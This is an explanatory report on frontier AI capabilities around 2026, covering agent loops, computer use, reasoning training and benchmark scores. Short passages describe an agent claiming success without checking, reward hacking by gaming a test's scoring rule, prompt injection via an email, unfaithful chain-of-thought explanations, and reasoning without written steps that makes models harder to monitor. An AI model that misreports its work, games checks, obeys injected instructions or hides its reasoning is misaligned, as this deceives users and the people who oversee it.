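# What AI Systems Can Do in the Mid-2020s: Reasoning, Vision, Computer Use and Multi-Step Work

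## What these systems are and how they act

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI systems built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the early 2020s people used them mostly to answer questions and draft prose. By 2026 the strongest systems also work through hard problems in mathematics and science, interpret photographs and charts, operate ordinary computer programs, and finish jobs that would take a person hours or days. Researchers have tested all four abilities, but their results can be hard to compare, partly because the tests measure different things and partly because the "model" named in a published result is usually a model plus a lot of other software.

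A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. In mid-November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Google then released Gemini 4 Neon, which took third place according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Each company also sells a lighter model for everyday work: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

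A product name can cover more than one model. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). The two differ in their safeguards. When Fable's filters block a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Opus model writes the answer instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). This fallback affects test results. When OpenAI compared Astra with Fable on professional assignments, Astra's result covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine that a fallback model handled (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

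### Tokens, images and reasoning

Language models read and write tokens, which are small units of text or image. A short common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, outputs the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Vision-language models also take images as input and turn each one into tokens. The leading models of late 2026 are all of this type. Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Computer use tool*, gives the size of one screenshot as roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens.

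The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, counting the instructions, any documents and pictures, and the model's own earlier output. Material outside the window has no effect on what the model outputs next. Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*, and so does Gemini 4 Neon. A window of that size would hold between 550 and 1,000 screenshots if it held nothing else.

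A model can answer a question directly, without writing out intermediate steps. Researchers call this fast reasoning, or system one, a term from psychology. In slow reasoning, or system two, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train models to do this largely by rewarding sequences of steps that end in correct answers. Most frontier models now have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model writes to itself before it answers or acts; Gemini 4 Neon has four levels. Higher effort uses more tokens and takes longer. In the comparison of Astra with Fable, OpenAI ran Astra at "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum. Even a careful comparison may therefore not hold this setting equal, and a score quoted without the effort level is incomplete.

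### The agent loop

A model on its own only outputs tokens, so it cannot press a button or open a file. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and chooses the next action. Each action taken through software, such as a click, a search or a command, is a tool call. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits, and carries out the tool calls. Engineers at OpenAI sometimes use "agent" to mean the harness itself.

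Suppose someone gets an email moving a dental appointment to Thursday 14 January at 3 pm and asks an agent to put the new time in their calendar. Anthropic's guide describes a mechanism for this kind of job in which the harness controls a simulated desktop and the model can request 17 different actions. For the appointment, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the instruction and a description of the available actions. The model requests a screenshot.
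2. The harness captures the screen and returns the picture, which shows an inbox.
3. The model outputs a click with two coordinates, say 512 pixels from the left edge and 240 from the top, where the dentist's message sits in the list. The harness clicks there.
4. A new screenshot shows the open message. If the print is too small, the model can request an enlarged view of one region.
5. With the date and time now in its context window, the model requests several actions together: click the calendar's button for a new event, type "Dentist" and the time, take another screenshot. The harness runs them in order. If one fails it skips the rest, since the later actions assumed that the earlier ones had worked, and returns an error.
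6. The model checks the latest screenshot against the instruction. If the event has landed on Wednesday, the next action is a correction.
7. When the model replies in plain text with no tool call, the harness stops the loop. It also stops after a fixed number of rounds (ten in Anthropic's sample code), so that a confused agent cannot run up costs forever.

The weak point of this basic loop is the check. Nothing outside the model confirms that the event exists, so the work ends when the model outputs that it is finished, even if it isn't. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without looking at the result, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and state whether the step worked.

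The harness causes some failures that look like the model's mistakes. Anthropic's systems reject images above a certain size, so the harness has to shrink screenshots from larger screens. In one of the company's examples, a screen 1,512 pixels wide and 982 high, each screenshot shrinks by about 12%, and the model gives coordinates for the smaller image. If the programmer forgets to scale those coordinates back up, a click meant for a button 1,000 pixels from the left edge lands about 120 pixels short, and the task can fail even though the model chose the right spot.

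The email brings a different hazard because a stranger wrote it. It could contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox somewhere. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude in some circumstances follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company trains its models to resist such commands and runs filters on what the tools return, but still advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data.

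### Three ways to control a computer

The calendar example is computer use in the strict sense, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Its great advantage is that it works on almost any program people can use, without special support from the software. It is also slow and uses many tokens, and Anthropic lists drop-down menus, scroll bars and spreadsheet cells among the things Claude has trouble with.

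An agent given a structured description of the screen does not need to work out coordinates for its clicks. Browsers maintain an accessibility tree, an outline of each page that lets screen-reading software describe it to blind users. The tree includes each element's role, name, value, state and place in the hierarchy, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation page */accessibilityTree*. In a short example for Playwright, a browser automation tool, an agent adds "Buy groceries" to a to-do list without using any screenshots. The harness returns a few lines of text, one of which describes a text box with the reference e5. The agent types into e5, and the next description contains a checkbox for the new item and the words "1 item left".

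According to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, references of this kind keep working when a page's layout shifts and fixed coordinates would miss, and reading the tree often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. The references expire when the page changes substantially, and the agent then has to read the page again. Maps and drawing programs that paint their own pixels, embedded videos, and remote desktop windows may have no usable elements in the tree, so the agent has to work from screenshots and clicks instead. Anthropic's browser tool lets the model switch between the two methods within one task.

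On the command line, an agent types text commands and gets text back. This suits work on files, so programming agents rely on it. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a user who asks Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to fix a bug in a login module. The agent might start by looking through the code and running the project's tests to find the failure. After changing the code it would test again, correct a formatting mistake, and finish with one more test run. Each test run checks the work without depending on the model's reading of an image, and I expect much of the gap between programming agents and office agents comes from this.

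Developers usually combine the methods. Claude typically uses a command line and a text editor as well as a mouse and keyboard, so if asked to change forty cells in a spreadsheet, it may edit the file directly instead of clicking through the cells. This is fine for the user, but a test of how well a model reads and operates a screen then measures something different, so researchers need to know which tools the harness allowed.

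### What a harness adds

Besides running tool calls, a harness manages permissions, limits the agent's access and decides what goes into the context window. It can greatly affect results. Google reports that on one programming test, SWE-sweep, Gemini 4 Neon scored more than three times as high in Google's own Antigravity harness as in a minimal one. OpenAI says in footnotes to *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the predecessor to GPT-6.2 Astra, that its harness changed two settings on one puzzle test and that the model received an extra paragraph of advice about writing clean code on a programming test. None of this is improper, and real users also get a harness, but the scores measure the model and harness together.

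A harness can also become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so the company's engineers added resets that gave it a fresh context window. Such fixes assume there are things a model cannot do alone, and the engineers caution that these assumptions stop being true as models improve.

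Much of a harness's work on long jobs is managing the model's limited context window. As Anthropic points out, an agent in a loop keeps producing material that might matter later, and someone or something has to choose what stays. Deleting old screenshots saves space, but on Anthropic's newest models it also invalidates the written reasoning that came after the deleted picture. In another method, called compaction, the model summarises the session so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each round of compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alternative for programming work. The agent keeps running notes across windows and can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

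Saved files do the same job across separate sessions. InfoQ (2026) quoted the practitioner Artem Bredikhin as saying that "every new context window is amnesia". Bredikhin's remedies were a written list of features to build, compulsory tests, progress saved in small labelled steps, and a start-up script that gives every session a working program to begin from. The next session reads the state of the project from the disk.

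An agent can also divide work among subagents, which are other agents that it starts and directs. Each subagent has its own context window, so the main agent only has to read the results. Engineers at Anthropic built complete applications over several hours with three agents, one to plan, one to write the program and one to evaluate it. With this division, no agent reviews its own work, though the evaluator is still a model. Mediasat reported that in November 2026 an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a prototype operating system.

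### Kinds of evidence

That operating system starts up on a laptop, which shows that such a thing can be done but not how many similar attempts would fail. Most of the evidence about frontier models comes from nine kinds of study, which suit different questions.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Change one condition, such as the amount of reasoning, and hold the rest fixed | Under what conditions can a model do this at all? |
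| Examinations | Set questions with known answers | Can a model solve problems this hard, and what share of them? |
| Simulated desktops | Give an agent a virtual computer and a chore, then inspect the result | How often does an agent finish ordinary computer work? |
| Timed tasks | Establish how long people need for each task, then set it for agents | How long a job can an agent finish? |
| Audits | Search the tests for errors, leaks and loopholes | Do the scores mean what they seem to mean? |
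| Repeated runs | Set the same task many times | How often does a success repeat? |
| Comparisons with professionals | Have experts judge agents' work beside people's | How good is the work compared with a person's? |
| Workplace trials and records | Track time, output and mistakes in real jobs | Does the work get faster or better, and at what cost? |
| Individual cases | Reconstruct one success or failure in detail | Can this happen at all, and what harm can follow? |

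Many of these studies use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. A human baseline is the score that people got on the same benchmark under stated conditions. The conditions matter because experts with plenty of time set a very different standard from paid volunteers in a hurry.

Scoring rules differ too. A partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that were met, while binary completion is the share of tasks in which every requirement was met. Suppose the dental appointment has four checkpoints: the right day, the right time, the right title, and no damage to other entries. An agent that gets only the time wrong earns a partial score of 75% but fails under binary completion. The binary rule is probably the better measure here, because the patient would turn up at the wrong hour. OpenAI's headline figures for GPT-6 Astra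 on OSWorld 2.0, a test on simulated desktops, are partial scores.

Contamination and reward hacking can make a benchmark overstate a system's abilities. Contamination means that the model's training data included benchmark tasks or answers. Because of this risk, OpenAI built a new cybersecurity test for GPT-6 Astra from software flaws of the previous three months. Reward hacking means earning a score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task. If the calendar test only searched the computer's files for the words "14 January", an agent could pass by saving those words in an empty document.

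## Experiments on fast and slow reasoning

A simple experiment on a language model is to give it the same questions twice, once without room to write out its working and once with it. The names for the two conditions, "System 1" and "System 2", come from psychology. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced them in 2000 as neutral labels for a distinction shared by several competing theories of human reasoning, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous. System 1 thinking is quick and automatic, like recognising a friend's face. System 2 thinking is slow and takes effort. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents. It takes a moment's work to see that the bat alone would then cost $1.10, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

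The terms spread in machine learning after Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2019 lecture that the networks of the time were good at the first kind of thinking and needed new methods for the second. The analogy describes behaviour quite well. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the language model PaLM primary-school word problems, with a few solved examples in the prompt. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples showed only the answers, and 57% when they also showed the working. The analogy extends to some cases where deliberation makes performance worse. People get worse at picking up the pattern in strings from a made-up grammar if they try to put the rule into words, and Ryan Liu and colleagues found in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in writing, scored up to 36 percentage points below GPT-4o on this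 kind of task.

The analogy does not extend to the mechanism, because a language model has no separate system for slow reasoning. The same network, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), produces every token of both a quick answer and a long proof. The difference is how much text the model writes before it answers, and even a long stretch of that text may be poorly reasoned.

### Why written steps help

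Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that each token passes through the layers in order, and each layer applies its own mathematical operations. In a reasoning model, the text of the intermediate steps then goes back through all the layers to produce the next step. The computation for each token is therefore fixed, and the model uses the same number of layers to produce the word "the" as the answer to a hard sum.

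Many models split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so a model that directly answers 4,738 × 6,259 = 29,655,142 might output the tokens 296, 551 and 42. The last token is fairly easy because the final two digits of the product depend only on the final two digits of each factor (38 × 59 = 2,242). The middle token is harder because almost every digit in both factors affects it, as do the carries, and the model has to work all of this out in one pass through its layers. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and that models' wrong answers often had the correct first and last digits.

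With written steps, the same model can proceed like this:

1. 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000
2. 4,738 × 200 = 947,600
3. 4,738 × 50 = 236,900
4. 4,738 × 9 = 42,642
5. 28,428,000 + 947,600 = 29,375,600
6. 29,375,600 + 236,900 = 29,612,500
7. 29,612,500 + 42,642 = 29,655,142

Each line needs one small calculation on numbers already in the context window. If 4,738 × 6 is still too much, the model can break it down further: 6 × 8 is 48, so write 8 and carry 4, and so on. The seven lines take about a hundred tokens, so the model makes about a hundred passes through the network instead of three. The text also serves as working memory, because the model can read back the partial results it needs. But a mistake in line 2 makes everything after it wrong unless the model goes back and checks.

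### How training produces slow reasoning

Early users got models to write out their steps by asking for them. Developers then found that they could train models to reason well at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025, in the paper on its model DeepSeek-R1. The purest version, which DeepSeek called R1-Zero, works as follows.

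1. Start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text.
2. Collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a single final number, or programming tasks with tests.
3. Have the model make a group of attempts at each problem. A short instruction tells it to put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another.
4. Give each attempt a reward for a correct answer, and a reward for following the format. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
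5. Compare each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt *i* earned reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is *A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean) ÷ standard deviation, with both figures taken over the group.
6. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.
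7. Repeat with new problems.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 were right or all 16 wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others.

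On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, although training did not reward length. Attempts that tried a second approach or rechecked a result were right more often, so training made them more common. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched languages halfway. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 good examples, mostly of reasoning, trained on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also covered ordinary requests.

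This kind of training seems to account for much of the recent progress. OpenAI has published a history of its base models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the shift to reasoning models and other training after the base model. The measure is imperfect, partly because models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare. Perplexity has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so the newest models benefit from both better base models and the training that follows.

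### Changing only the effort

Running a current model at different effort settings is a cleaner experiment than comparing a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly. The best-documented results come from OSWorld 2.0, a test of long chores on simulated desktops, and those for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, are the easiest to interpret. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), which introduced the test, reports runs of Sonnet at medium and maximum effort on the same release, with the same limit of 500 steps. According to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, maximum effort raised the partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% and the cost per task from $14.40 to $22.30. But the number of tasks Sonnet completed in full fell from ten (9.3%) to nine (8.3%), so the cost per completed task rose from about $155 to about $268.

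Claude Opus 5, a later and much stronger model, has results at five effort levels. Snorkel AI lists each level twice.

| Effort | Tasks completed in full (two entries) | Partial score (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.8%, 22.3% | 59.1%, 54.9% |
| Medium | 25.3%, 33.0% | 60.5%, 64.9% |
| High | 29.0%, 36.9% | 63.8%, 68.9% |
| Extra high | 30.2%, 33.3% | 67.7%, 73.1% |
| Maximum | 31.4%, 44.3% | 68.3%, 77.7% |

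The lowest and highest scores, 54.9% and 77.7%, may not be comparable because they may come from different versions of the test. The version numbers suggest that the developers issued at least one release in June 2026 and one in August, but the leaderboard doesn't label any row with its release. The scores don't clearly show which release each entry used either. At each effort level from medium upwards, one entry is ahead on both measures, but at low effort the entry with the higher partial score completed fewer tasks, so it could belong with either series. Nine of the ten completion figures also can't come from a single run over all 108 tasks, because none of them corresponds to a whole number of tasks. For example, 44.33% would be 47.9 tasks. Some entries probably leave out tasks or average several runs.

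However the entries pair up, Opus 5 scored at least 9 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort on both measures. The gain could be as large as 23 points in partial score and 26 in completed tasks. More effort clearly helped Opus 5 finish work, but it did not do so for Sonnet 4.6.

Snorkel AI gives no costs for Opus 5, but the paper has token counts for slightly older models, each at its highest effort. GPT-5.5 generated about 37,000 tokens per task and completed 13.0% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 generated about 150,000 and completed 18.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 generated about 224,000 and completed 20.6%. Opus 4.8 generated about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, but its completion rate was under 8 points higher and its partial score about 5 points higher. Because these are different models, the figures can't isolate the effect of effort. At its highest effort, Opus 4.8 cost about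 $72 per task.

A better model can get a better result in less time. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task on the offline part of the August release, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score across effort levels, so it doesn't show whether the highest setting scored best.

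### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which cast doubt on whether written reasoning was reasoning in any general sense. They used four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The researchers compared models that reason before answering with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off.

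On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with far less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but past a certain difficulty the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Two other findings attracted more attention. Near that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they had room for more. And when the prompt included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same difficulty.

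*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* was the quickest reply. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus and later described it as a joke that went viral, but its objections were serious. A full list of moves for the larger towers would not fit within the models' output limits, and some models had written that they were cutting the list short for this reason. The Apple team had also counted models as failing versions of another puzzle, a river crossing, that have no solution: those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, models wrote a correct one.

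A month later Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they kept only the solvable river crossings, models solved versions with more than a hundred pairs. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give their moves in stages. Eight discs need only 255 moves, which should fit in a few thousand tokens, so output limits cannot fully explain the failures. Another cause is probably that small error rates compound over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete ten discs without an error only about 36% of the time, and fifteen discs almost never.

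The two sides mostly disagree about what a long list of moves measures. The Apple team thought a reasoning system should at least be able to carry out a known procedure reliably. Critics replied that the reasoning lies in finding the procedure, and that writing out a thousand moves is closer to a test of transcription. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split the twenty-disc puzzle into 1,048,575 single moves. They had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose each move several times, and accepted a move once it was far enough ahead in the vote. The system made no mistakes. This fits the view that models fail at the longer towers because small slips accumulate, though the researchers had to divide up the task themselves. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of new environments that a player has to work out by exploring,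 now makes it hard to believe that models have a general inability to solve unfamiliar puzzles.

### When longer reasoning does harm

Other work from 2025 found tasks where more reasoning made the answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models the same questions with increasingly large reasoning budgets. One question said that a person has an apple and an orange, with a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, and asked how many fruits the person has. The answer is two. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often the percentage distracted them. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring this type of distraction, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to solve the famous puzzle instead.

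In a more realistic task, the models had to predict students' grades from data about their habits. With little reasoning, they sensibly relied on hours of study. With more, they shifted towards weaker clues such as sleep and stress. Giving them a few examples with the correct grades largely fixed this. The researchers built these tasks to draw out failures, so the results can't show how common the problem is in everyday use. But they are a reason to test the effort setting for a given task instead of always choosing the highest, particularly when a question is easy and comes with a lot of irrelevant detail.

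### Do the written steps reflect the computation?

The written steps in the multiplication above must reflect the model's reasoning to some extent, because the later lines use numbers from the earlier ones. But training rewards only the answer, so the text need not be a complete record of that reasoning. Anthropic tested this in April 2025 by adding hints to exam questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that this measure is too strict, because a hint can shape the steps without being mentioned. For some models, other measures judged faithful more than half of the explanations that this one had marked unfaithful. Even by those measures, a fair number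 of explanations leave out something that affected the answer.

### Reasoning with no written steps

Models have also become much better at solving problems without writing anything first. In December 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a set of easy mathematics problems to estimate the length of problem, measured by how long a human would take, that models could answer immediately with a 50% success rate. The published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every nine months. The human times are rough because they are Opus 4.5's own estimates for a typical AIME participant.

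At that pace the best models would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published newer results on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out its working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model the institute tested had got beyond about 6 minutes. These human times are also estimates, and the institute's problems may not match Redwood's, but the jump is far too large to be explained by differences in method.

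One possible explanation was that Astra had met the problems in training. Rohan Subramani checked this by inventing new questions, 24 prompts in all, that chain several facts together. Subramani ran each one at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, told the models to answer at once, and confirmed that they had used no reasoning tokens. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave Belgrade's airport its name. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. Subramani then made the chain longer:

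| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five linked facts when at least one of them is obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Both models scored zero on a cipher puzzle. The decline down the table is consistent with a fixed amount of computation per token, since each extra link uses up some of the layers until none are left.

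Astra may simply have more computation available. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that reasoning without written steps improves with lower base-model perplexity and with some changes to the network's architecture. One such change may be looping, in which a token goes through the same block of layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice to get the depth of 44 layers without extra weights. OpenAI uses looping in part of Astra, according to Kahn. Subramani suspects that it helps more than the added depth alone would, because a second pass gives the network another chance to look up a fact that depends on one it has already found.

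Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer even the longest airport question in under two minutes. Astra usually gets that question wrong, yet it solves mathematics problems that take people 40 minutes. Human working time is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In the airport questions, the model has to find the city before it can look up the airport, whereas it can probably work on several parts of a mathematics problem at once.

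## Examinations in mathematics, science and unfamiliar puzzles

A closed examination is the simplest kind of benchmark. Examiners write questions whose answers they already know, and a program compares each model's final answer with the key. This makes exams easy to repeat and avoids arguments about the quality of an essay, but a model can get the point through bad reasoning or lose it through a slip in the last line of good work. Because the answers must be known beforehand, a closed exam can't cover the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved during 2026.

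Developers often quote three of these exams when they launch a model. The scores below come from the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which gives each model's best result at any effort level. Newer flagship models have since come out, so the scores are current only as of that month.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (version 2) | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
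|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 94.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 93.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 92.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 93.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 95.3% | – |

### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, and professional mathematicians wrote the problems. The first three tiers contain 300 problems. Tier 4 adds 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Models can use Python while they work and submit their answers as Python code. They get no partial credit, according to Our World in Data.

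In a sample problem from the lower tiers of *FrontierMath* (Elliot Glazer and colleagues, 2024), the solver has to find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 such that the curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must have real coefficients and only odd powers of *x*, with a coefficient of 1 on the highest power and −19 on *x*. The answer is *p*(19). The polynomial that works satisfies *p*(*u* + 1/*u*) = *u*<sup>19</sup> + 1/*u*<sup>19</sup>, and its curve splits into one line and nine other pieces. The remaining calculation is short and gives a 25-digit number, which is practically impossible to guess and which a program can check instantly. But a model that recognised this family of polynomials could answer correctly without proving that no other polynomial fits.

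Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose quickly. In late 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch has not made public (13%). A few months later GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of them (31%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI has access to 28 of these problems and their solutions, while Epoch holds back the other 20, which raised the worry that OpenAI's models might have an advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see, solving 10 of those 20 and 5 of the 28.

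Epoch revised the exam during this rise, correcting 135 problems across all tiers and removing 12 for version 2, according to Digital Applied (2026). Every model's score rose while the rankings stayed much the same, probably because the old key had marked some correct answers wrong. The 31% and Astra's 97.6% therefore aren't directly comparable, though the corrections alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The figures 97.6%, 87.8% and 73.2% correspond to 40, 36 and 30 problems out of 41, so Astra seems to have missed only one.

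### GPQA Diamond and the problem of saturation

David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject. The researchers wanted questions that other specialists in the subject could answer but highly skilled people from other fields could not, even with a search engine. These outsiders spent more than half an hour on each question on average and got 34% right, when guessing would get 25%. Specialists got 65%. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

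A typical physics question might give the lifetimes of two excited quantum states and ask which of four energy gaps is wide enough to tell them apart. The solver needs to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy. For a lifetime of a billionth of a second, the uncertainty is about 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> electronvolts, so the gap has to be well above that. A physicist can work this out in one line of arithmetic, but an outsider may not know which formula to use.

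Astra's 96.0% means it answered 190 of 198 questions correctly. The six models in the table are within 3.4 points of one another, or about seven questions. With so few questions, a model that would get 95% right in the long run could easily score 3 points higher or lower by luck, so we can learn almost nothing from the order of the models in that column. Researchers call an exam saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them, even if one is far more capable. Any remaining errors may be faults in the questions. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic already considered GPQA Diamond saturated in June 2026, when its best model scored 94%. Anthropic's models still scored far apart on RiemannBench, a harder test of research mathematics, where Claude Opus 4.8 got 34% and Claude Mythos 5 got 55%.

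When models score near the maximum on an exam, safety filters can affect their scores more than ability does. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters sent about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions from exams like these, to an older model. Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, but 56% if refusals counted as wrong answers, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

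### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 because few existing exams were still hard for models. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote its 2,500 questions. About 40% are in mathematics, and the rest range across the sciences and humanities. One question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription shown from a Roman tombstone. Another asks how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird's tail. Most questions need a short exact answer, and a language model judges whether the answer matches the key. A score labeled "with tools" usually means that the model could search the web and run code.

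GPT-4o scored about 3% when the exam came out. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% with tools, while Astra, the strongest model in the table on the other two exams, scored 57.2%. Some of the remaining errors are failures on very obscure material, and others are refusals. Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the questions.

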